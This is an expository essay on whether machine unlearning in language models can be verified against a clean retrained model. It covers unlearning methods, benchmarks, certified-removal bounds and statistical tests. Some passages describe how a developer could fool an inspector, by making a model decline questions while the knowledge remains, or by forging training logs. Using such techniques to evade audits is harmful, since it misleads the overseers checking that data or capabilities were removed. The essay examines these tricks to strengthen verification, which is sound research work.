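# Whether machine unlearning can be verified by comparison with a clean model

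## What unlearning does to a model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. Suppose a developer says its language model has forgotten the laboratory methods of dangerous virology, and an inspector wants to check. The inspector can ask the model virology questions, but a developer can easily produce poor answers by training the model to decline such questions or by damaging it. A more demanding check compares the model with one that never learned the subject. How much that comparison can show depends on what unlearning methods do to a network and what they were built to achieve.

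The *original model* has trained on everything, including the data to be forgotten. An unlearning method modifies it to produce the *unlearned model*. The *clean model* is the one the developer would have had by leaving that data out from the start. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) splits the training data $D$ into a *forget set* $D_f$ and a *retain set* $D_r$, which is everything else. Training on $D$ gives the original model, and the same training run on $D_r$ alone gives a clean model, one of many possible, since training involves chance. Other papers call the clean model the retrained model, the oracle or the gold standard.

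A developer who could afford to train the clean model would use it. Retraining a large language model for every deletion request costs far too much, so most work on language models concerns approximate unlearning, in which developers modify the original model to try to bring it close to the clean one.

People want unlearning for privacy and for safety. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) starts from individuals' legal right to have their data erased, and mentions the chatbot Iruda, whose output included real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. For safety, a developer may want to remove a dangerous capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the privacy setting, the forget and retain sets divide up the actual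 training data, and the aim is a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set. In the capability setting, both sets are curated samples of unwanted and wanted material, and neither has to come from the training data. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), adds that a fact or a skill may come from records nobody can identify. The clean model is therefore the goal by definition in privacy cases, but for capability removal somebody has to choose and build one as a standard of comparison, and a developer might be content with a model that is worse at virology than any clean model would be.

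### Fine-tuning, activations and membership

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to lower a *loss*. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a smaller data set after the main training, or pretraining. All the unlearning methods below are forms of fine-tuning.

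Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer turns the vectors it receives into new ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's *activations*, also called hidden states or representations. The last of them, the pre-logit activations, feed the step that computes scores for the next token. To compare the activations $a$ and $b$ of two models on the same text, researchers often use cosine similarity:

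$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on length, so a vector and a copy fifty times longer have a similarity of 1. An unlearning method can change a vector's direction, length or both, but cosine similarity detects only the change in direction.

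*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's loss, which tends to be lower on text from the training set. Researchers measure how well a method works with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen outside example. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

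When applied to unlearning, the test compares the forget set with fresh text of the same kind. A clean model was trained on neither, so its AUROC should be near 0.5. If an unlearned model scores 0.8, the forget set still looks more like training data than the fresh text does. A score of 0.2 means the forget set looks less like training data than the fresh text, which is just as far from the clean model's result, so a lower score is not always better.

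### The objective, and three ways of filling it in

Most unlearning by fine-tuning minimises a sum of two terms. In the notation of Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, with $\theta$ standing for the weights, it is

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, by some chosen measure. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set, and the weight $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two losses. Xu and colleagues write the same objective with an optional third term that penalises deviation from the original model.

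The retain loss may be the ordinary training loss on retained text, or it may measure how far the model's behaviour on that text is from the original model's. This distance is often a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second form uses the original model as its fixed reference, not a clean model.

**Gradient ascent** is the oldest of the three methods for language models. Jang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for erasing specific passages, and it amounts to running training backwards. For a prompt $x$ with true continuation $y$ from the forget set, the model computes the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the update moves the weights so that this probability falls. The quantity to minimise is

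$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The rationale is that training on the forget set raised the probability, so lowering it should roughly undo the training. But the logarithm has no lower bound, so halving a probability of one in a million lowers the loss by as much as halving a probability of one in two. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the gradient does not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the forgotten label, so the weights keep moving at a constant rate. They note that the model may come close to the clean one and then move past it. In their language-model experiments, this led to what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model produced gibberish on every subject. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, the match with a clean model was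 best at the sixth gradient step and then worsened drastically.

Jang and colleagues measured how much of a passage the model could reproduce from prefixes of varying length, and how often its top guess for the next token was right. They counted the passage as forgotten once both figures were at or below the average for text outside the training data. That average is a reasonable stand-in for a clean model's score, but the criterion sets no lower limit, so a model that has collapsed on the passage also passes. A common variant of their method, gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which protects other abilities but leaves the forget term unchanged.

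**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half, treating every forget-set answer as rejected. With $p_{\mathrm{orig}}$ for the original model's probabilities and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

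Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight

$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\mathrm{orig}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W=1$. With $\beta=1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth, so the updates weaken as the probability drops. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression that the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

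Zhang and colleagues state that the goal is a model that behaves like the retrained one, but their loss, NPO, does not encode that goal. The loss is lowest when the probability of the true answer is zero, and the mechanism that slows the unlearning depends on the original model's probability. Take two questions to which the original model gives the right answer with probability 0.9. A clean model might give the right answer with probability 0.6 on the first, because it is easy to guess, and 0.01 on the second. Neither NPO nor gradient ascent contains anything that could distinguish these cases.

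Unlearning can still make a model resemble the clean model as a side effect. With a retain loss added, NPO made the model answer forget-set questions fluently but wrongly, in sentences of the right form, much as one would expect from a model that had never seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form while NPO removes the facts. Their main comparison also favored resemblance, because they took each method at the training epoch where it best matched the clean model, which requires having a clean model.

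**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it for hazardous knowledge. The procedure begins with a frozen copy of the original model and one chosen layer. It draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and holds it fixed from then on. For each token $t$ of a forget text, it penalises the squared distance between the activation $h_\theta(t)$ at that layer and the vector $c\cdot u$, where $c$ is a scaling constant. For each token of a retain text, it penalises the squared distance from the frozen model's activation:

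$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t\in D_f}\,\|h_\theta(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in D_r}\,\|h_\theta(t)-h_{\mathrm{orig}}(t)\|^2$$

The averages run over the tokens of each text and then over texts. The method updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues found that long activation vectors in the earlier layers make it hard for later layers to process the text, as they intended.

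RMU therefore trains a model to give every token of a hazardous text the same activation. No clean model would do that. A network that had never read a virology paper would still represent a verb differently from the name of a virus, and nothing in its training would push either towards a randomly chosen direction. Chen and colleagues give an example from Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters. When asked about a plague attack, the original model writes a fluent explanation, while the RMU version emits a broken string in which the word "Answer" keeps recurring. Models that lack knowledge of a subject usually make up a more coherent answer. Chen and colleagues went on to build detectors for unlearned models.

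Li and colleagues wanted RMU to lower test scores on hazardous knowledge and preserve general ability, rather than to imitate retraining. The method did well on those two aims, apart from large losses in the neighbouring subjects of virology and computer security.

A loss that trains a model to resemble a clean one is easy to write. Lee and colleagues used one as an idealised case for research, minimising the KL divergence between their model's outputs and the clean model's on both the forget and the retain data. But computing this loss requires the clean model, and a developer who already has one has little need to unlearn anything.

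### TOFU and WMDP

Two data sets recur throughout this research, and they suit the clean-model comparison very unequally.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A model is fine-tuned on all the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors don't exist, the fine-tuning data is the only source of facts about them. A clean model can therefore be made with little compute, by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (late 2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

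Maini and colleagues needed invented facts that were hard to guess. In a trial batch of 50 fictional authors, however, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, often 1975, and filled the book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". For the final set, the researchers fixed birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and title words in advance.

A model that has never seen the correct answers still scores above zero on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it was trained on the TOFU authors and 0.98 afterwards. Some of the overlap occurs because the correct answer repeats words from the question. An unlearned model that scores near zero is therefore doing worse than a model that never learned the facts. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) compared methods on the 5% and 10% tasks and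 found that the existing ones scored well below the retrained model on the forget set and gave mostly nonsensical answers.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is Li and colleagues' set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, to test knowledge that is close to or leads up to dangerous knowledge. The questions are used only for testing. The forget set is separate and consists of biology papers from the PubMed database and material from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used this setup in November 2026.

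RMU's results on WMDP, as Li and colleagues report them, look like this (accuracy in per cent, where blind guessing gives 25; MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge):

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |

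Scores after RMU may be lower than a clean model's, so the drop towards 25 doesn't necessarily show ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right. A model that knows no biology but has some skill at multiple-choice tests could therefore score well above 31.

WMDP alone cannot settle that, because it does not include a clean model. Zephyr and Yi learned their biology in pretraining, from documents scattered through a very large corpus, so making a clean model would require pretraining again without those documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained clean models from scratch at a modest scale, 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering text about dual-use biology out of the data. Most studies that use WMDP have no clean model for comparison.

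### Three questions to keep apart

An inspector might ask whether the model differs from its original, whether it differs from a clean model, or whether it still holds the content that unlearning was meant to remove. The literature often conflates these questions, but the answer to one does not necessarily determine the answers to the others.

Successful unlearning makes a model differ from its original, but so does perfect retraining, so detecting a change is not evidence of failure. A difference from a clean model is more informative, but it does not show that knowledge survives. RMU could in principle remove every trace of virology from a network and still leave it with activations that no clean model would have. Conversely, a developer could train a model to say "I don't know" to every question about virology, and its answers might look like those of a cautious clean model while the knowledge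 remained intact in the weights. *Erased, but Not Gone* describes a similar gap, where forgetting looks successful in the outputs but information about the forget set can still be recovered from the activations.

Recovering information about forgotten data from a model does not by itself show that unlearning failed to remove it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) examined classifiers that had to forget one class of examples. After unlearning, they no longer assigned anything to that class, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen activations, could still identify it with high accuracy. The same probe also did well on a clean model, trained only on the retain set, which contained no examples of the class. Features learned from the other classes were enough to separate it. A probe's score on an unlearned model is therefore evidence of residual knowledge only to the extent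 that it exceeds the score on a clean model.

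## What counts as a clean model

Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so a developer who retrains twice without the forget set gets two different networks, both equally clean. A probe score from one clean model is therefore only one of many that retraining could give. To account for this, the formal definitions of unlearning compare the distribution of models that an unlearning procedure could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce.

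### Exact and certified unlearning

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, set out the strictest version. Their starting point was an email in which the UK Biobank, a genetic and medical database with half a million participants, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. Researchers had by then trained thousands of classifiers on it. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, with all its random choices, and let $R$ be a procedure that receives the data set $D$, the trained model $A(D)$ and a record $x$ to delete. Then $R$ is an exact deletion procedure if, for every data set and every record,

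$$R(D, A(D), x) \overset{d}{=} A(D\setminus x)$$

The symbol means equality in distribution, so for any set of models, both sides are equally likely to produce a model in that set. Retraining from scratch satisfies this trivially. Xu and colleagues point out that matching answers on a list of prompts does not, however long the list.

Exact deletion can leave a model unchanged. Ginart and colleagues developed a deletion procedure for *k*-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups and represents each group by its average. Their version rounds each average to the nearest point on a grid. Removing one patient among thousands barely moves an average, and rounding usually removes the difference. When a deletion request arrives, the procedure checks its saved records to see whether the rounded averages would have been different without that patient. It retrains only if they would have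 been, and otherwise keeps the current averages, which is still exact deletion. An inspector who finds the same averages before and after therefore can't conclude that the request wasn't processed.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the equality. A removal procedure $M$ achieves $\varepsilon$-certified removal if, for every data set, every record and every set $T$ of possible models,

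$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)}{P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

A looser form allows a small extra probability $\delta$. Writing $P_U(T)$ and $P_C(T)$ for the probabilities that unlearning and clean retraining produce a model in $T$, it requires

$$P_U(T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_C(T)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_C(T)\le e^{\varepsilon}P_U(T)+\delta$$

This is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishability. Retraining is the case where both numbers are zero.

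Requiring the unlearned weights to be close to the clean ones is not enough, because they can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model with one weight per input feature, where each training example has a single non-zero feature that no other example shares. If the weights start at zero and one example is left out of training, the weight for that example's feature stays at exactly zero. If the example is instead used in training and an unlearning method then shrinks that weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the clean one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was there.

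To fix this, they add random noise to the loss during the original training. When a deletion request comes in, they correct the weights with one Newton step, an update that uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The correction is slightly off, and the noise hides the error. The clean model in this guarantee is also trained with this noise, because the noise is part of $A$. The method covers linear models with convex losses, such as logistic regression. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU have no such guarantee on a language model.

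### What a value of ε permits

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, runs either the unlearning procedure or a clean retraining depending on the result, and hands the finished model to a tester, who has to say which it was. Let $a$ be the probability that the tester recognises an unlearned model and $b$ the probability that the tester recognises a clean one. Applying the definition to the set of models that the tester calls unlearned, and then to the set the tester calls clean, gives

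$$a\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-b)+\delta,\qquad b\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a)+\delta$$

Adding the two and rearranging gives a limit on the tester's accuracy:

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) proves an equivalent bound for differential privacy, a related guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the distribution of trained models. With $\delta=0$, a tester can be right at most 52.5% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and at most 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1. A tester can reach 99% only if $\varepsilon$ is at least about 4.6.

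The bound is an average over all verdicts, so a nonzero $\delta$ can allow some verdicts to be certain. With $\delta=0.01$, a procedure could leave an unmistakable mark in one model out of a hundred and still satisfy the definition. A tester who gave a positive verdict only on seeing the mark would always be right. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows the same for differential privacy, where the probability that a positive verdict is correct is not always bounded once $\delta$ is above zero.

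These accuracies concern whole models, each drawn afresh. A researcher could instead collect thousands of answers from one unlearned model and one clean model, and train a classifier to tell which model produced an answer. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, it does not follow that $\varepsilon$ is at least 4.6, because the classifier has learned the differences between two particular networks, and the same method might distinguish two clean models just as well. Showing with 95% confidence that a tester is right about fresh models at least 99% of the time would require the tester to judge 299 independently produced models without a mistake. Every unlearned model among them would need its own original model, trained from a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices), because the definition also counts the randomness of the original training.

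### Clean-to-clean variation

An inspector with fewer models can still run a simple test by picking one score in advance, say word overlap with the correct answers on the forget set, and computing it for the suspect model and for $k$ clean models. If the suspect is also a clean model, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $k+1$, so it ranks first with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With one clean model it is 0.5, with four it is 0.2, and it takes 19 to reach the conventional 0.05. Unlearned models can err in both directions, and an inspector who treats both unusually low and unusually high scores as suspicious needs 39. TOFU's statistical test can give far smaller p-values from a single pair of models, but only because it treats questions, rather than models, as the samples.

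Training 19 clean models is practical on TOFU. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on it in about ten minutes (*On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, 2025), so 19 would take a little over three hours.

Their study was mostly about image classifiers. They trained each one from 75 different seeds and then ran every unlearning method ten times on each result. The usual practice is to train one original model and repeat only the unlearning, between three and ten times. With $I$ training seeds and $J$ unlearning runs for each, the variance of the average score is

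$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where the two variances are the parts due to the original training and to the unlearning. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second part.

For several methods, the variance between training seeds was very large. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, is deterministic. When it was used to remove a whole class of images, accuracy on that class still varied between training seeds with an average variance of 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating the average accuracy to an interval two points wide would take about 1,750 training seeds. For another method, which retrains on the forget set with random labels, this accuracy hardly varied between training seeds.

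Retrained models typically varied much less than the unlearned ones. If a method's results vary more than those of retraining, it does not meet the definition of exact unlearning, even if its average is right. Because unlearned models vary so much, a published result from one original model may also depend a good deal on luck.

*SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between unlearned and retrained classifiers over ten seeds, using photographs of 105 celebrities. When a method had to forget everything about one person, the gap in accuracy on that person had a standard deviation of about six points or less. When it had to forget a random 0.1% of the photographs, the spread was much larger. The gap was −49 points with a standard deviation of 34 for random labels on one network, and −55 with a standard deviation of 38 for Selective Synaptic Dampening on another. But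 0.1% of this data set is at most 18 photographs, so a single photograph changes the accuracy by more than five points. Each new seed also changed the initial weights, the order of the data, the choice of photographs to forget and the random steps in the unlearning all at once. The results are a reason not to rely on one seed, but they do not isolate how much clean models differ from each other.

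That gap in the evidence is wider for language models. TOFU models share a pretrained base, so retraining one from a new seed varies only the fine-tuning. The spread among models pretrained from scratch with different seeds could be larger or smaller, and measuring it would require many expensive pretraining runs.

### The argument that retraining cannot be matched

Yu, He and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that a large family of methods cannot reliably reach the clean model. They call the goal retrain equivalence, and consider it met when the average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a set of test inputs is below some tolerance.

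Developers train language models in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, each on its own data. Two developers who use the same data in a different order end up with different models. An unlearning method is *local* if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss do. Such a method has no information about the order of training, so it cannot correct for it. If both developers apply the same local method to approximate the same retrained model, and the method leaves their models far enough apart, at most one of them can be close to that retrained model.

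What remains is to show that the models do end up far apart. Yu and colleagues prove this for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Let $X$ hold the $k$ inputs of the forget set, let $\eta$ be the step size, and let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the two models' weights after $t$ steps of gradient ascent. The labels are the same for both models and cancel when one update is subtracted from the other, which leaves

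$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

The matrix enlarges any part of the difference that lies along the forget-set inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. After enough steps, the squared distance between the models' predictions is at least a constant times $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $\rho$ is a positive number that depends on the data and the step size. If $\rho$ is 0.1, this bound grows by a factor of about 117 over 25 steps.

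The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Gradient ascent overshoots the clean model if it runs too long, whatever the order of training. Developers therefore stop early, and the theorem guarantees nothing for short runs. The shared target is also questionable, because a developer who trained on A and then B would presumably retrain in that order, and so would aim at a different clean model from a developer who started with B.

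The experiments deal with both points. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four data sets: general instructions, the TOFU authors, grade-school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in a fixed order and put the refusals first, second, third or last. Then they unlearned the refusals. Since the other three stages always came in the same order, all four versions of a model have the same clean counterpart. After one pass through the forget set, the average log probability of refusal phrases in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had dropped by these amounts (SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not refer to the original model):

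| Position of the refusal stage | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Last | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had only just learned the material. Side effects also depended on the order. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

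In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two differently worded harmful answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, using six different training orders. They then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely, while in the other two, both did. So the same method and forget set affected only a specific wording in some models, but something closer to its meaning in others.

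These results compare the unlearned models only with each other, so we can't conclude from them that every short run ends up far from the clean model. The table also has only one figure per combination, and Lanyon and colleagues showed that changing the seed alone can change results substantially. Still, the pattern appears in 13 of 15 cases, which is unlikely to be chance, and I expect the dependence on order is real.

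The argument does not cover methods that use the retain set, which include gradient difference, RMU and NPO with a retain loss, although Yu and colleagues doubt that a small sample of generic text is enough for difficult cases. It also does not cover certified methods such as Guo and colleagues' Newton step, which needs the remaining data, or cases where the developer prepared for deletion during training. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes one such scheme, SISA, which divides the data into separate portions, trains a network on each and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only one network, and the result is exact.

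### The same weights from different histories

Yu and colleagues show that training on the same data can produce different models. Thudi and colleagues argue that a model can also be the same after training on different data. They compare training to building a castle from Lego blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants his back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle unchanged.

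In training, the blocks are minibatches, the small groups of examples whose average gradient determines each step. Suppose the developer has kept a log of every step, with the weights before and after and the minibatch in between. To remove a record from the log, the developer looks for another minibatch that doesn't contain it and produces almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the update from a single example and $b$ is the size of the minibatch, the probability that the averaged update differs from its expected value by more than $\tau$ is at most

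$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

With large enough minibatches, almost any two drawn from the same source will give nearly the same training step. A developer can therefore replace each minibatch in the training log that contains the record with one that doesn't. This produces a plausible log of training without the record, but leaves the final weights unchanged. If a model counted as unlearned whenever training on the retain set could have produced its weights, this model would count before any unlearning had been done.

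Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They sampled minibatches of 1,000 at random from the other images and found replacements whose steps differed from the recorded ones by about $10^{-6}$. Whether that is small enough depends on the verifier's tolerance. Some error is unavoidable, because computers round their sums and different hardware adds numbers in different orders. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this benign error and found that the errors from existing forging methods are often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would catch these forgeries. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that finding a valid minibatch with exactly the same gradient may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

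Given that reply, the log can still serve as evidence, at least against the forgeries known in 2024. The reply doesn't help an inspector who has only the weights, and it doesn't address exact duplicates, where the replacement is perfect. Whether a model is clean depends on how the developer trained it, which may not be detectable from the finished weights. The distributional definitions handle this better than a definition based on how close the weights are, because they fix the training algorithm, including the rule for drawing minibatches. Under ordinary random sampling, a long sequence of carefully chosen minibatches is possible but extremely improbable. Somebody still has to check which algorithm the developer ran, which is Thudi and colleagues' main conclusion.

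A comparison with clean models can therefore provide evidence against a claim that a model is clean, but it cannot prove the claim, since a model that saw the data may look just like one that didn't. For instance, the claim is hard to believe when RMU has given every token of a virology text the same activation.

### Clean references in practice

Researchers use four kinds of reference, which differ most on facts that a model can infer from the retained data. Suppose the forget set is a newspaper article that names a man's employer, and the retained data includes a conference programme that lists him as a speaker for the same company. A model that was not trained on the article may still name the employer.

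Full retraining handles this correctly by definition. The clean model is supposed to contain whatever it learned from the retained data, so an unlearned model that outputs the employer's name has not failed. The man may object, but his complaint is then about the choice of forget set. If he asked for the fact to be removed, the developer has to find every document that reveals or implies it. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed, and retraining without the listed records would then produce a reference model that can still output the fact.

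**A model fine-tuned without the forget set** is the usual reference on TOFU. It keeps anything the base model learned in pretraining, which is harmless for invented authors but not for real people or well-known books. Even with invented authors, the reference gets a lot right. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU without 5% of the authors and tested it on those authors. Given a question and the preceding tokens of the correct answer, it predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time. Much of that is presumably grammar and names repeated from the question, so the figure doesn't measure how many facts the model could infer.

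**Pretraining on filtered data** produces the nearest thing to a clean model for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues' models, pretrained without dual-use biology data, are an example. If the filter removes papers on a dangerous technique but leaves textbooks from which a capable model could reconstruct it, the reference model may be more capable than the developer wants. If the filter also removes the textbooks, the reference model will lack ordinary biology that the unlearned model was supposed to keep, and the two will differ for that reason. Neither filter is the correct one, because a request to remove a capability doesn't specify which records to remove. A filtered model is also a useful baseline for how fast a network can learn the subject from scratch.

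**Paired model suites** include a clean model by design. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens of English text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a perturbed one in the same way, except that they inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the perturbed model's training data. They chose at random whether to insert each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts from the corpus, so that the standard model would not be trained on them by accident.

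Of the four, Hubble handles inferable facts best because it lets researchers measure them. Its invented biographies include a nationality, a name chosen to suit it, and a long random identifier. A standard model could often guess the nationality from the name, but not the identifier. Its score on each item is a baseline for what a model can know without seeing the text. Another model, trained only on reworded versions of the biographies, could still supply personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times in training, the 8-billion-parameter version supplied these details from the name alone more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. If a developer deleted one wording and kept the others, the clean model would therefore still know the facts. The chats never state the speakers' personal profiles, but when given a profile, the best model picked the right username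 from ten candidates 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The suite also offers a practical counterpart to Thudi and colleagues' argument, because some of its models were trained on the inserted texts but are hard to tell from clean ones on its tests. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final one-billion-parameter model showed no memorisation of them on these tests. Membership inference from the loss of the largest perturbed model gave an AUROC of only about 0.54 for passages it had seen once, against 1.0 for those it had seen 256 times.

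The whole Hubble project took 200,000 GPU hours and produced one standard model for each size and corpus. With only one reference model, the ranking test can't give a p-value below 0.5. The random assignment partly makes up for this, because the texts left out of training are a fair comparison for those included, even within a single model.

The standard model is also too clean a target for unlearning, because it lacks all the inserted texts, including those to be kept. Wei and colleagues therefore used two models to define the target when they tested unlearning. They took texts that the largest perturbed model had been trained on 256 times and tried to remove half of them. The ideal result would match the standard model on that half and the perturbed model on everything else. RMU and two other methods all moved the model towards the standard one on the texts to be forgotten, but missed the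 target because they also damaged its memory of the texts it was meant to keep.

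## Comparing outputs with those of a clean model

An inspector who has an unlearned model and a clean one can ask both the same questions. Their answers will differ somewhat, as would those of two clean models, so the inspector needs to measure the difference and decide how much to accept. TOFU included a measure called forget quality in 2024, and researchers were still using its statistical test in 2026.

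### Forget quality

For each question about an invented author, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same form. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrase gives historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers gives romance. The *truth ratio* compares the probabilities that a model assigns to them:

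$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the paraphrase, $\hat a_i$ a wrong answer and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability per token than the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues chose a ratio because two clean models trained from different seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

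The next step is to collect the ratios for the whole forget set, once from the unlearned model and once from a clean one. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_C(x)$ the same share for the clean model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between these two curves:

$$D=\sup_x|F_U(x)-F_C(x)|$$

With $n$ questions per model, the test rejects the hypothesis that both sets of ratios come from the same distribution, at significance level $\alpha$, if

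$$D>\sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

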